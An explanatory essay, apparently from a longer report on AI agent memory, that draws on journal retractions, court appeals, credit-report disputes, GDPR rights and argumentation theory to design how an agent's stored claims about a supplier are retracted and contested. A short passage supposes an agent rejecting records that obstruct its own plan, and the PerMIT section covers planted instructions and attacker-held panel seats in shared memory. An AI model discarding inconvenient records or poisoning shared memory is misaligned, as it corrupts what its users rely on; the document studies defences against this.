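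## How science retracts findings, and why they persist

Scientific papers depend on one another much as an agent's records do, but when a paper is retracted, no program follows the links to the work built on it. The journal publishes a notice and relies on readers to find it. Researchers have measured how often readers miss these notices.

### From a complaint to a decision

A retraction case can start when a reader, an author or a university tells a journal's editor that something is wrong with a paper. Many editors follow guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) give the final decision to the editor, unless the editor has a conflict of interest. The publisher can help with the inquiry and recommend an outcome, but the decision should not depend on its business interests. Retraction is meant to correct the literature,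 not to punish authors, so a paper can be retracted for an honest mistake as well as for fraud.

During the inquiry, the editor may ask the authors for more information. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also advises editors, in ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, to consider informing the authors' institutions and funders. The inquiry can lead to three kinds of notice, which Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarizes:

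| Notice | When the editor should use it |
|---|---|
| Correction | A small error leaves the conclusions intact, and there was no misconduct. |
| Expression of concern | The concerns are serious and credible, but the evidence is inconclusive or the inquiry is unfinished. |
| Retraction | There is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or that misconduct occurred. |

The grounds for retraction include plagiarism, manipulated peer review and authorship that nobody can verify. An editor should also consider retracting a review article if its conclusions rely on papers that journals have since corrected or retracted.

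An editor issues an expression of concern to warn readers about a paper before reaching a verdict on it. COPE recommends one if the inquiry will take several months. The inquiry may end in a correction or a retraction, or the editor may find the concern was mistaken. If nobody can settle the question, the expression of concern can stay in place permanently.

COPE wants editors to retract a paper as soon as they are confident it is seriously flawed, even if the authors are not cooperating or their university has not finished investigating, but it sets no deadline. In Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, Andrew Grey, who has exposed many flawed papers, argues that a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, says the time needed to decide varies too widely for a fixed limit. That is a reason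 not to set a deadline for the investigation, but it doesn't explain why a journal should need months to publish a decision it has already made.

Authors can object to a retraction, but they can't veto it. Ideally they sign it, but if they refuse, the editor can sign it alone. Some authors threaten to sue, but *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions*, from the publishing service JAMS, advises editors that authors usually have no legal grounds if the journal investigated properly. Authors have more protection when a journal retracts a large batch of papers because of organized fraud, such as by a paper mill (a business that sells fake papers). The batch may include papers by authors who had no part in the fraud, and COPE recommends offering them a new review before the notices appear.

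### A notice that stays attached to the paper

A retracted paper normally remains public. NISO, a US standards body, explains how to label it in *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024). The publisher should add "RETRACTED:" to the start of the title, including the colon to distinguish a retracted paper from, for example, an article about "Retracted Teeth". It should also watermark the PDF and put the retraction date at the top of the pages. The retraction notice is a separate publication that is free to read, and the notice and the paper should link to each other.

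In rare cases the publisher removes the text, for example because it endangers public health or someone's privacy. The title, authors' names and date stay, much like the empty marker an agent can leave after erasing a record.

The publisher should then tell the databases and archives that hold the paper. Where feasible, it should also tell those responsible for work that relies heavily on the paper, who decide for themselves what to do. NISO points out that some retractions require no change to related work, for instance when the journal published the wrong version. Anyone who relies on a paper therefore needs to know why the journal retracted it. A notice may omit the reason because a university has not consented to its release, so readers should not assume there was no misconduct just because the notice doesn't mention any.

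NISO's recommendations are voluntary, and labelling was inconsistent before they appeared. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (2023) checked 120 retracted papers and found that only 98 were clearly labelled as retracted on at least one public version.

### Thousands of retractions, often years late

*Nature* counted more than 10,000 retractions in 2023, a record at the time. Most came from one publisher, Hindawi, which was retracting papers produced by organized fraud. The annual total therefore depends heavily on when publishers retract large batches, so a rise doesn't show that new research has become less reliable.

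*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,330 retracted clinical trials. Half were retracted more than 21 months after publication, and a quarter after more than seven years. Journals initiated 85% of the retractions and authors only 9%. Much of the delay can come after someone complains. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the median wait between a complaint and the journal's first correction is 22 months.

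*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined the 7,813 retracted papers listed in August 2020 by PubMed, a large index of biomedical research. Journals had retracted 55% of them within two years of publication. This share will fall as journals retract more old papers, because any paper published in 2019 and already on the list had to have been retracted within two years. One of the papers retracted in 2020 was 45 years old.

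### Citations that don't mention the retraction

Hsiao and Schneider also collected 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after the year of its retraction. A program searched each passage and the five sentences on either side for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn", and checked whether the article also cited the retraction notice. The researchers then read the matches. Only 722 passages (5.4%) came from articles that acknowledged the retraction. Citations appeared in much the same parts of an article before and after retraction, mostly in the introduction and the discussion, which suggests that authors kept using the papers in the same way.

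Publicity seems to make citations more likely to acknowledge a retraction. In 2004 the *Lancet* retracted part of a paper that had wrongly linked a childhood vaccine to autism, and in 2010 it retracted the rest. Hsiao and Schneider report that 38% of the paper's citations from 2005 to 2010 acknowledged a retraction, compared with 72% of those from 2011 to 2018. Few retractions get nearly as much news coverage as this one did.

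A trial of omega-3 fatty acids shows how a false result can outlive its retraction. A respiratory medicine journal published the trial in 2005 and retracted it in 2008 because the data were falsified. A later case study, which Hsiao and Schneider summarize, examined 112 citations made after the retraction and found that only five mentioned it. It also found 23 articles that seemed to draw on the trial's information without citing it. They had taken the information from other papers that did cite it. A reader who checked every reference in one of those 23 articles would not have found the retracted trial, because it was more than one step away. Tether's links address this problem.

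It is less clear whether retraction reduces citations. Most papers are cited less as they age, so simply comparing citations before and after retraction exaggerates its effect. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 preprint by Studd and colleagues on 172 papers about clinical trials, all by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 and attached some other notice to 79. Citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then fell at similar rates, with or without a notice. The notices appeared five years after publication on average, when citations were due to fall anyway. Studd and colleagues had themselves reported these papers to the journals, and a single researcher's work may not be typical. An earlier study of 387 retracted trials did find that citations decreased.

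### Retracted trials inside medical reviews

A retracted result matters more when it enters a calculation than when it is only cited in passing. This happens in systematic reviews, which collect all the trials on a medical question and often combine their results into one estimate, using a meta-analysis. Xu and colleagues identified 1,330 retracted trials, of which 312 had entered at least one meta-analysis. Those 312 trials affected 847 reviews. The researchers reproduced 3,902 of the meta-analyses, then recalculated them without the retracted trials.

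| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Which treatment came out ahead | 8.4% |
| Whether the result was statistically significant | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

In about four out of five cases, the result kept both its direction and its significance. Results based on many trials were more robust. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with ten trials as with 20 or more.

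One review compared droperidol with granisetron for nausea after surgery. Across all 19 trials, nausea was 36% more common with droperidol. Removing the retracted trials left only three, which showed no clear difference. In the same review, all eight trials of whether droperidol causes dizziness were later retracted. That leaves no evidence either way, so the retractions don't show that the drug causes dizziness. In 5% of the affected meta-analyses, every trial was retracted.

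Better checking by the reviewers would have prevented only some of the damage. Of the 847 reviews, 324 appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials, so a search might have caught it. The other 523 appeared before any retraction, so someone needed to tell the reviewers later, and the reviewers needed to act on the news. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026), only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

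The errors can also reach the guidelines that doctors follow. Xu and colleagues identified 68 reviews in which removing the retracted trials substantially changed a conclusion, and found 157 guideline documents that drew on those reviews. Not all 157 necessarily gave bad advice, because a guideline can cite a review without using the conclusion that changed. For example, a guideline on nausea after surgery cited the review of droperidol but did not use its comparison with granisetron.

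Xu and colleagues also estimate that a retracted trial affects about three reviews on average, but that average covers only the 312 trials that were included in a review. The search found no reviews that included the other three-quarters of retracted trials.

### Why people keep using a claim they know is wrong

Most authors who cite a retracted paper have probably not seen the retraction notice, but seeing it may not stop them from relying on the paper. Psychologists have found that people keep using information after learning it was false, and call this the *continued influence effect*.

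In an experiment Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reported cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later one said the closet had actually been empty. When the researchers asked questions such as what could have caused the explosions, many people still mentioned the paint or the gas, including people who remembered the correction. People mentioned these much less often if the messages also gave evidence of another cause, arson.

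People may keep relying on a corrected claim because they build an account of what happened, and a correction that offers no other cause leaves a gap in it. They then fall back on the old cause because they prefer a complete account. Another explanation is that the original claim comes to mind more easily than the correction. An alternative cause could help in either case, because it fills the gap and gives people something else to recall. Warnings also help, though less completely. In 2010, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang found that telling people about this tendency in advance reduced it but did not eliminate it.

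The alternative has to be true, and sometimes nobody knows a true one. After the forgery, for instance, the agent can't simply replace R1 with a claim that the solvent is impure, but it can fill the gap with what it does know, such as the result of the test in R5.

Outdated records also misled language models in Murshed's tests, but dating the records solved almost all of that problem. People, by contrast, can remember a correction and still be misled. Software can also omit withdrawn text from the model's input, a remedy people lack.

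### Whether AI tools notice retractions

An agent that collects research findings might rely on its language model to recognize retracted papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this with 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Three open-weight models, running without internet access, read each paper's title and abstract and judged whether it had been retracted. All the retractions were old enough to appear in the models' training data. GPT OSS 120B recognized 18% of them, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. For 125 of the papers, no model recognized the retraction. The models often answered that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, as if they had only searched the text they were given.

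The models raised few false alarms. Given titles and abstracts of papers in good standing, they wrongly called 28 retracted and gave about 48,800 correct answers. But because so few papers are retracted, even this low error rate would make most warnings wrong. If 100 papers out of 100,000 had been retracted, a model would flag about 15 of them at these rates, along with 57 sound papers. The models also invented convincing details, including a complete retraction notice for a paper that no journal had retracted.

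The models could not have worked out the answer by looking for mistakes either. When Thelwall asked them whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods, they answered yes for most articles in every journal tested. Gemma answered yes for nearly all articles in some journals.

Tools that can search the web did better but still performed poorly. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025, using 15 retracted articles. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article itself, and then asked whether and why it had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling all five questions correctly for eight articles. The other general-purpose tools did so for between four and seven, and three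 tools designed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none. In their overviews and lists of articles, Microsoft Copilot included retracted articles without a warning in two of 15 cases, and SciSpace did so in eight.

The scoring was strict, since one vague answer out of five counted as a failure. Newer versions may also do better. But the first two questions matter most in practice, because someone who asks for an overview doesn't know there is a retraction to ask about.

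Research tools cite far fewer retracted papers when they are connected to a list of retractions. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to beSpacific. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the magazine reported that Consensus had cited 18 of them without a warning. Consensus then added data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in August it cited only five.

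A claim from a retracted paper may still be true, because a journal may retract a paper for plagiarism or missing data. When asked about such a claim, the right answer is often that the paper no longer supports it, followed by whatever other evidence there is. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether claims from retracted articles were true. ChatGPT mostly endorsed the claims, at least in part, and called only 1% false. The 1% figure is less bad than it sounds, since some of the claims may be true.

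### A retraction notice for the purity claim

An agent could give R1 a notice much like a journal's:

| Part of the notice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | RETRACTED: S's solvent is pure enough. |
| Reason | The certificate of purity was not genuine. |
| What is known instead | The purity is unknown. Protocol P worked with a bottle from the old factory (R5). |
| Records to re-examine | R3, and any orders based on it |

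The word "RETRACTED" belongs in the text of the claim because it is then copied along with the claim. A status in a separate field is easy to lose, as when Graphiti's default search ignored the marks Graphiti had put on outdated facts. The agent can use the reason for the retraction to judge which other claims may be affected. If it had retracted R1 only because it had saved the same claim twice, it would not need to recheck R3.

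An agent that saves a finding from a published paper should also save the paper's identifier, and look up the paper's current status before relying on the finding for anything important. If it checks only when it saves the finding, it will miss any later retraction.

Other features of the scientific system are not worth copying. Journals usually retract whole papers, though NISO allows partial retractions, while an agent can withdraw one claim and keep the rest of the document. Publishers often don't know who relies on a paper, so they announce the retraction widely and hope it reaches those people. An agent that has tracked which records depend on a claim can find the affected ones automatically.

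The agent also has less reason to be slow than a journal, which has to be careful because a retraction can damage a career. The agent can stop relying on R1 as soon as it has a credible doubt, even if that means a late order or an extra test. It should be more careful about what it writes down. If it has found only that the certificate was not genuine, writing "S forged its certificate" turns a finding about a document into an accusation, when someone else may have deceived S. R4, the note about missed deliveries, is already an accusation, and S has good reason to want a hearing before the agent acts on it.

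## Appeal: legal models and how an agent's stored claims could be contested

Supplier S, which is outside the laboratory, wants someone to rule that R4, the note about its missed deliveries, is wrong. Courts have long had rules for requests like this, and US credit bureaus must answer them within a fixed time.

### The parts of an appeal

An appeal asks a second decision-maker to review what a first one decided. The rules vary between countries and types of case. In an ordinary civil case in the US federal courts, they are roughly these:

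| Question | Usual rule |
|---|---|
| Who may appeal (standing)? | A party whom the judgment harmed |
| How soon? | Within 30 days of the judgment, or 60 if the federal government is a party |
| What may the court review? | Final decisions, on the evidence from the trial and the objections the parties raised there |
| How much does it defer to the trial judge? | Not at all on questions of law; on facts, it accepts the judge's findings unless they are clearly wrong |
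| When is the matter closed? | When the appeals or the time for them run out; the same parties can't then sue again over the same claim |

Appeal courts defer to a trial judge's findings of fact partly because the judge heard the witnesses and both sides' arguments. The note R4 doesn't warrant the same deference, because another agent wrote it without asking S anything. A reviewer should therefore look at the evidence afresh. If someone at the laboratory had already heard S and confirmed the note, a second reviewer would have more reason to let it stand.

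Closing a case means that some wrong judgments stand. Courts accept this because otherwise nobody could rely on a judgment, and a rich party could keep suing until the other side ran out of money. But in the federal courts, the losing party can ask the trial court to reopen a case because of new evidence or the other side's fraud, usually within a year. An agent could apply a similar test and reopen a ruling on R4 only if S has evidence that it could not have produced the first time.

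### Reversing a judgment and overruling a precedent

Reversing a judgment changes the outcome of one case, while overruling a precedent rejects a rule that other courts have been following. The US Supreme Court did both in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963). It reversed the judgment against Clarence Gideon, whom Florida had tried for a serious crime without giving him a lawyer. It also overruled *Betts v. Brady*, a 1942 decision that had often allowed states to do this, so courts across the country had to stop applying the old rule.

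A change in the rule doesn't necessarily reopen closed cases. In the 1970s, seven lawsuits accused a group of department stores of fixing prices, and a court dismissed all seven. The plaintiffs in five appealed, and their cases resumed after the Supreme Court interpreted the law differently in another case. In *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs in the other two, who had not appealed, could not sue again, even if the judgment against them rested on a rule that courts no longer accepted.

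The purchasing agent could hold records of both kinds. R4 is a finding about one supplier, whereas "treat a supplier as unreliable after two missed deliveries" would be a rule. If S proves R4 wrong, the agent should withdraw R4 and can keep the rule. If the laboratory drops the rule as too harsh, R4 may still be true, but the agent has to reconsider every supplier it rated using the rule, though it would normally leave completed orders alone.

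Lawyers check whether a case still has authority with a *citator*, a service that lists the later decisions citing the case and labels their effect on it. Frank Shepard started one in the 1870s by selling gummed labels that lawyers stuck into their law books. In KeyCite, a modern citator, a red flag means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, and a yellow flag means that a later court has criticized or limited it without overruling it. The lawyer still has to read the later decision, because the case may remain good law on other points. KeyCite also warns about cases that relied on an overruled decision, even if no court has yet rejected them, and dependency links provide the same kind of warning for an agent's records.

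Citators make errors too. In 2018 the law librarian Paul Hellyer compared the leading services and found that KeyCite and Shepard's each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative references he examined.

### Time limits on what a credit bureau may report

A credit bureau's files resemble an agent's store more than a court's judgments do. The bureau keeps claims about people, gets most of them from lenders, and passes them to companies that act on them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, now part of the U.S. Code, limits how long adverse claims can be used in this way:

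| Item | Limit on reporting |
|---|---|
| Bankruptcies | 10 years |
| Debts in collection and most other adverse items | 7 years |
| Lawsuits, civil judgments and arrests | 7 years, or until the legal deadline for suing has passed if that is later |
| Criminal convictions | None |

These limits apply only to the bureau's reports, so the bureau can keep an old item in its file. It may still report the item to a lender or insurer considering a loan or life insurance policy of $150,000 or more, or to an employer filling a job that pays at least $75,000. A lender with more money at risk has more reason to consult weak evidence, but the exception doesn't account for the applicant, who also has more to lose from an outdated claim.

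For a debt in collection, the seven years start 180 days after the borrower fell behind, so a lender can't push back the expiry date by waiting to pass the debt to a collector. Likewise, an agent shouldn't be able to extend an old note's expiry date by saving it again. The law also makes the nationwide bureaus wait a year after a veteran's medical treatment before reporting a debt that they know arose from it, which gives the government time to pay. An agent could similarly hold back an accusation for a few days while it asks the accused for an answer.

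### How a person disputes an item

The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* gives the person described in a file the right to challenge it, and sets a deadline for each step:

1. The person tells the bureau that an item is wrong or incomplete. The bureau must investigate free of charge within 30 days. It can take up to 15 more if the person sends relevant information during that time, unless it has already found the item wrong or impossible to verify.
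2. Within five business days, the bureau notifies the company that supplied the item and passes on the person's evidence.
3. The bureau may stop if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous or irrelevant, for example because the person gave too little information to investigate. It must then explain why within five business days and identify what it would need.
4. If the item proves wrong or incomplete, or if the bureau can't verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it and inform the supplier.
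5. The bureau sends the person the result and a revised report within five business days of finishing.

Until 1996, the law required only that the bureau investigate "within a reasonable period of time". The fixed deadline prevents a bureau from defeating a challenge by ignoring it. Together with the rule on unverifiable items, it also puts the burden of proof on the source, so a person doesn't have to prove that they paid a bill if nobody can show that they owed it.

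A deleted item may return only if its supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must tell the person in writing within five business days. This certification is weak protection because the law doesn't require the supplier to produce new evidence with it. The bureau also needs procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing by other routes. An agent has the same problem when it rereads the document behind a record it has withdrawn, because it could store the same claim again.

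If the investigation doesn't settle the matter, the person can add a short statement to the file. The bureau must then mark the item as disputed in later reports and include the statement or a summary. If an item is deleted or disputed, the person can also have the bureau notify any recipients they name who received it in the past six months, or in the past two years if the recipient was considering the person for a job.

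### How well credit disputes work

The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2012 that one in five consumers had an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute. It later followed up with 121 people whose disputes had left something unresolved. CBS News' *Some credit report errors never get fixed* reports that only 37 of them had come to accept the disputed information as correct. The other 84 may not all be right, since people have an interest in their own credit records, but the dispute process had ended without persuading them that the bureau's version was true.

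Credit reporting complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that forwards complaints to companies, have since risen from more than 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. That was at least three-quarters of the 6.6 million complaints of all kinds that the CFPB (2026) counted that year. The agency argues that people who abuse the process delay everyone else's complaints.

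The three main bureaus resolved 1.3 million complaints by changing something in 2024, and more in 2025. But ProPublica calculated that two of them, TransUnion and Experian, had sharply reduced the share they resolved in the consumer's favour. By October 2025, TransUnion was granting relief about half as often as before. Complaints rose so fast that the total could grow even as these shares fell. The lower shares could mean that more complaints were baseless or, as ProPublica's account suggests, that the bureaus took less care once the CFPB had lost much of its power. We can't tell which from these figures, because they don't show how many of the disputed items were true.

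### Restricting a claim while its accuracy is in dispute

US law lets a bureau go on reporting a disputed item while it investigates. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people more protection during that period, as one of four related rights:

- Article 16 lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement.
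- Article 17 contains the right to erasure. It applies on certain grounds, for example when the organization no longer needs the data, and its exceptions include free expression and legal claims.
- Article 18 lets a person who contests the accuracy of data have its use restricted while the organization checks it.
- Article 19 requires the organization to tell every recipient about a correction, erasure or restriction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

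During a restriction, the organization may store the data but may use it in other ways only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for an important public interest. It must warn the person before it lifts the restriction. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which covers the EU's own institutions, adds that software should normally enforce the restriction and clearly mark the data as unavailable for use. For an agent, that would mean filtering the record out of ordinary searches instead of relying on the model to act on a label.

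Article 19 would also be hard for agents to meet. Dependency links show which of an agent's own records used a claim, but to comply the agent would also need a separate log of every message in which it passed the claim to someone else.

Neither law would help S if S is a company, because both protect individuals. S would instead have to rely on its contract or the laboratory's own policy. If R4 listed a named driver as the cause of the late deliveries, the driver might have rights under the GDPR.

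### Who may challenge a record

An agent could accept challenges from at least four sources, each with its own weakness:

| Challenger | Reason to hear the challenge | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The agent acts for the user, who knows their own wishes best. | The user may remove true but inconvenient claims about other people. |
| The person or company described | They suffer from an error and often have evidence about it. | They have an interest in the outcome. |
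| Another agent | It may have newer information. | It may repeat the same bad source, or an attacker may control it. |
| The agent itself | It may notice a conflict while it works. | It may reject a record that stands in the way of its plan. |

Users have a strong case for appeal because they didn't ask for most of what an assistant stores about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) counted 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and traced only 4.64% to a user's command. Most of these memories may well be accurate, since Dash found that 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said.

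Memories can be less accurate when they concern what the user agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined how two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged. The agents recorded between 86% and 100% of the proposals they stored as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Only the user could reliably say that they had not agreed.

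Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, analysed the interfaces of 22 agent systems and suggested that regulators require that users be able to inspect, change, add to and delete an agent's memories. They also want rules to stop developers from hiding these controls deep in a settings menu. They studied designs and didn't test whether users would find and correct mistakes.

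Users can correct only what they can see. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) told five commercial assistants 83 personal details about invented people in ordinary conversation, then checked each assistant's memory page and asked it about each detail. On average, the assistants revealed 21 percentage points more of the details when asked than their memory pages showed. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude, while Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the details on a memory page. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still revealed some details, at average rates across the tests of 18% for ChatGPT and 2% for Claude.

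Even a complete memory page would not help S, which has no account with the laboratory's agent. S can't challenge R4 unless someone tells it the record exists, so the right to challenge a record is of little use without a duty to tell people about claims that count against them. The agent could send that notice before it first uses R4 to deny S an order.

Letting a user edit a claim also differs from an appeal, because the user decides alone. That is reasonable for the user's own preferences, but if a buyer at the laboratory could erase R4 to protect a friend who works for S, the laboratory would lose a true record without any hearing. For claims about other people, the software could treat the user's edit as a challenge and keep the old version until someone rules on it.

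### Deciding S's dispute of R4

Suppose S sends signed receipts that show both deliveries arriving on time. The agent that wrote R4 should supply its evidence, but it shouldn't decide the case, because it would be judging its own work. The purchasing agent could rule on small matters. If a contract depends on R4, a person at the laboratory should decide. The GDPR likewise gives individuals a right to human intervention and to contest the result when it permits a fully automated decision with serious effects on them because of a contract or consent.

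The purchasing agent could mark R4 as disputed, send the receipts to the other agent and give it ten days to produce the order numbers behind its note. What happens next depends on the reply:

| Evidence after ten days | Ruling | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The other agent produces nothing. | Unverified | It withdraws R4 without concluding that S was on time. |
| The order numbers belong to a different supplier. | Wrong | It retracts R4 and checks the other agent's notes about that supplier and S. |
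| The orders are S's, but one receipt is genuine. | Partly wrong | It changes R4 to "S missed one delivery". |
| The two sets of evidence are equally good. | Unresolved | It keeps R4 with S's statement attached, and does not cancel a contract on the strength of R4 alone. |

During those ten days, the agent should avoid actions it couldn't undo if the ruling went the other way. It shouldn't cancel S's contract because of R4, or sign a five-year contract as if R4 didn't exist. This rule is stricter than P-Mem's contested status, which leaves the earlier report in use.

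The ruling belongs in the store, with its date, its reasons and the evidence on each side. Without this record, the agent could not recognize a repeat of the complaint, and the other agent might write R4 again the following week.

Researchers have not yet tested an agent that gives an outsider such as S a hearing and a reasoned decision by a deadline. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists five requirements for governing an agent's memory: authorized writing, visible provenance, retrieval limited to the right people, rollback and verified deletion. The list does not include a dispute procedure, although provenance and rollback would make one easier to run.

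### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Once both sides have given their arguments, the agent needs a way to decide which records to keep. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the standard formal method in 1995. His *argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, without representing what the arguments are about.

An argument x is *acceptable* with respect to a set E if, for every argument y that attacks x, some member of E attacks y. The most cautious way to use this definition is to accept every argument that nothing attacks, add any argument that has now become acceptable, and repeat until nothing changes. The result is the *grounded extension*. Here is a dispute about R4 that goes through three stages:

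- A: S missed two deliveries, because the other agent's note reports them (R4).
- B: The note is worthless, because that agent was reading a different supplier's orders (a retraction).
- C: It was reading the right orders, because they carry S's account number (a rebuttal).

B attacks A, and C attacks B.

| Arguments so far | Accepted | Status of R4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | In force |
| A, B | B | Withdrawn |
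| A, B, C | C, then A | Reinstated |

At the last stage, nothing attacks C, so the agent accepts it. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so A becomes acceptable again. Nobody has to prove the missed deliveries again, as long as the agent kept R4 and the reason for withdrawing it.

S's receipts support the claim D, that both deliveries were on time. D contradicts A, so the two attack each other. If there are no other arguments, the grounded extension is empty, and the agent accepts neither. Dung also defined less cautious solutions, called *preferred extensions*, which are the largest sets of arguments that don't attack one another and that defend all their members. There are two here, {A} and {D}, so they don't determine which claim the agent should accept. If an independent courier's log then attacks A and nothing attacks the log, the agent accepts the log and D.

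The basic framework gives every attack the same force, so S's bare denial would have the same effect as its signed receipts. Later versions let a strong argument resist a weaker attacker. In the basic framework, if each new argument attacks only the one before it, A is accepted after an even number of replies and rejected after an odd number, so whoever replies last can control the result. A procedure therefore also needs a test for admitting arguments and a point at which the case closes.

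### PerMIT's dispute panels

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, built the nearest thing to an appeal procedure for agents' memories, a system in which many users and agents share a store of entries. An entry starts as untrusted, and each user (or a model acting as checker) must confirm its exact text before using it with a tool. After ten users have endorsed it for that tool, it becomes "community-confirmed" and new users can use it without checking it.

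Any user can start a dispute by rejecting an entry when asked to confirm it. The software flags the entry and freezes its promotion, but people can still use it if they confirm it themselves. If the entry was already community-confirmed, the software suspends that status. The next 31 eligible users who try to use the entry form a panel, with one vote each. People who have already judged the entry can't vote, and no single group of users can fill all the seats. The software restores the entry if 20 panelists vote to accept it and removes it if 12 vote to reject it. A full panel always reaches exactly one of these thresholds, because they add up to one more than the number of seats.

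Jiang and colleagues also limit how many challenges a user can have open at once, and allow each user to start only one dispute about the same text in each period. When a panel restores an entry, the failed challenge counts against the person who made it. A user's first failed challenge in a period carries no penalty, but a user who fails too often temporarily loses the right to start disputes. The designers set that limit above the rate at which honest users would make mistakes. Suspended users can still attach a warning to an entry, but it has no other effect. Someone who publishes an entry that a panel removes also faces penalties, beginning with a temporary ban on new submissions.

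The panel protects sound entries as long as attackers hold few seats. Jiang and colleagues prove that the chance of wrongly removing one is at most

e^(−2δ²(k − f)), where δ = p − m/(k − f)

Here k is the number of seats, f is the number that attackers hold, m is the number of votes needed to restore the entry, and p is the chance that an honest panelist accepts a sound entry. The formula applies when δ is positive. With k = 31, f = 1, m = 20 and p = 0.9, the limit is 3.8%. If honest panelists make their mistakes independently, the exact chance is much lower, but it rises steeply with the number of attackers:

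| Seats held by people who always reject | Chance that the panel removes a sound entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009% |
| 5 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 12 | 100% |

The panel's accuracy depends heavily on its members making errors independently. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, panelists who tended to make the same mistakes removed more sound entries and restored more harmful ones. Thirty-one copies of one language model would be a much weaker panel than 31 different reviewers.

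In five billion simulated attempts to promote a harmful entry, no attack strategy exceeded the theoretical limit on its success rate, although the simulated reviewers followed fixed probabilities. In a test with up to 90 real agents working on telephone support tasks, none of 12 planted instructions became community-confirmed. These results are good evidence that it is hard for false entries to gain authority, but they provide little evidence about whether someone with a fair complaint would win.

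PerMIT would not solve S's problem in any case. S could not start a dispute, because only users of the store can. Confirming an entry authorizes its use but doesn't establish that it is true, so panelists could restore R4 without looking at any delivery receipts. And few laboratories have 31 independent reviewers who all need to know about one supplier.

### Can false challenges erase true records?

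If records are easy to challenge, every unreliable supplier has a reason to dispute its own. The number of true records lost would then depend on which side bears the burden of proof. Suppose an agent holds 1,000 complaints about suppliers, of which 900 are true, and the suppliers dispute all of them. The sources of the complaints can verify 80% of the true ones and none of the false ones. The suppliers can disprove 60% of the false complaints and none of the true ones.

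| Rule | True complaints lost | False complaints kept |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw unless the source verifies | 180 | 0 |
| Keep unless the supplier disproves | 0 | 40 |

So the objection has force against the rule in US credit law. Withdrawing unverified complaints is better only if keeping a false one does more than 4.5 times as much harm as losing a true one (180/40). That may be true of a note that could get someone fired. It is unlikely to be true of a warning that a solvent caught fire, so the agent should keep that warning until someone disproves it.

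Better evidence changes this balance. If the sources could verify 98% of the true complaints, the agent would lose only 18 true complaints, and withdrawing would be the better rule even if a false complaint did half as much harm as losing a true one. An agent that saves the order numbers and delivery times with R4 can answer S's challenge years later, even if the agent that wrote the note no longer exists. An agent that saved only the claim would have to withdraw it as soon as a supplier objected.

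A supplier could also get a true record removed by challenging it repeatedly. If each hearing has a 5% chance of wrongly removing the record, a supplier that can ask for 14 hearings has a 51% chance of getting it removed (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Requiring new evidence for a second hearing prevents this. The requirement should apply to the claim, not its exact wording, or a supplier could get another hearing by rephrasing its complaint.

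S can also time a dispute to keep R4 out of a decision. If a dispute takes R4 out of use for 30 days, S can file one the day before the laboratory chooses a supplier for the year. Delaying the choice until the ruling removes this advantage. If the choice can't wait, the agent can show R4 and S's answer together to the person choosing.

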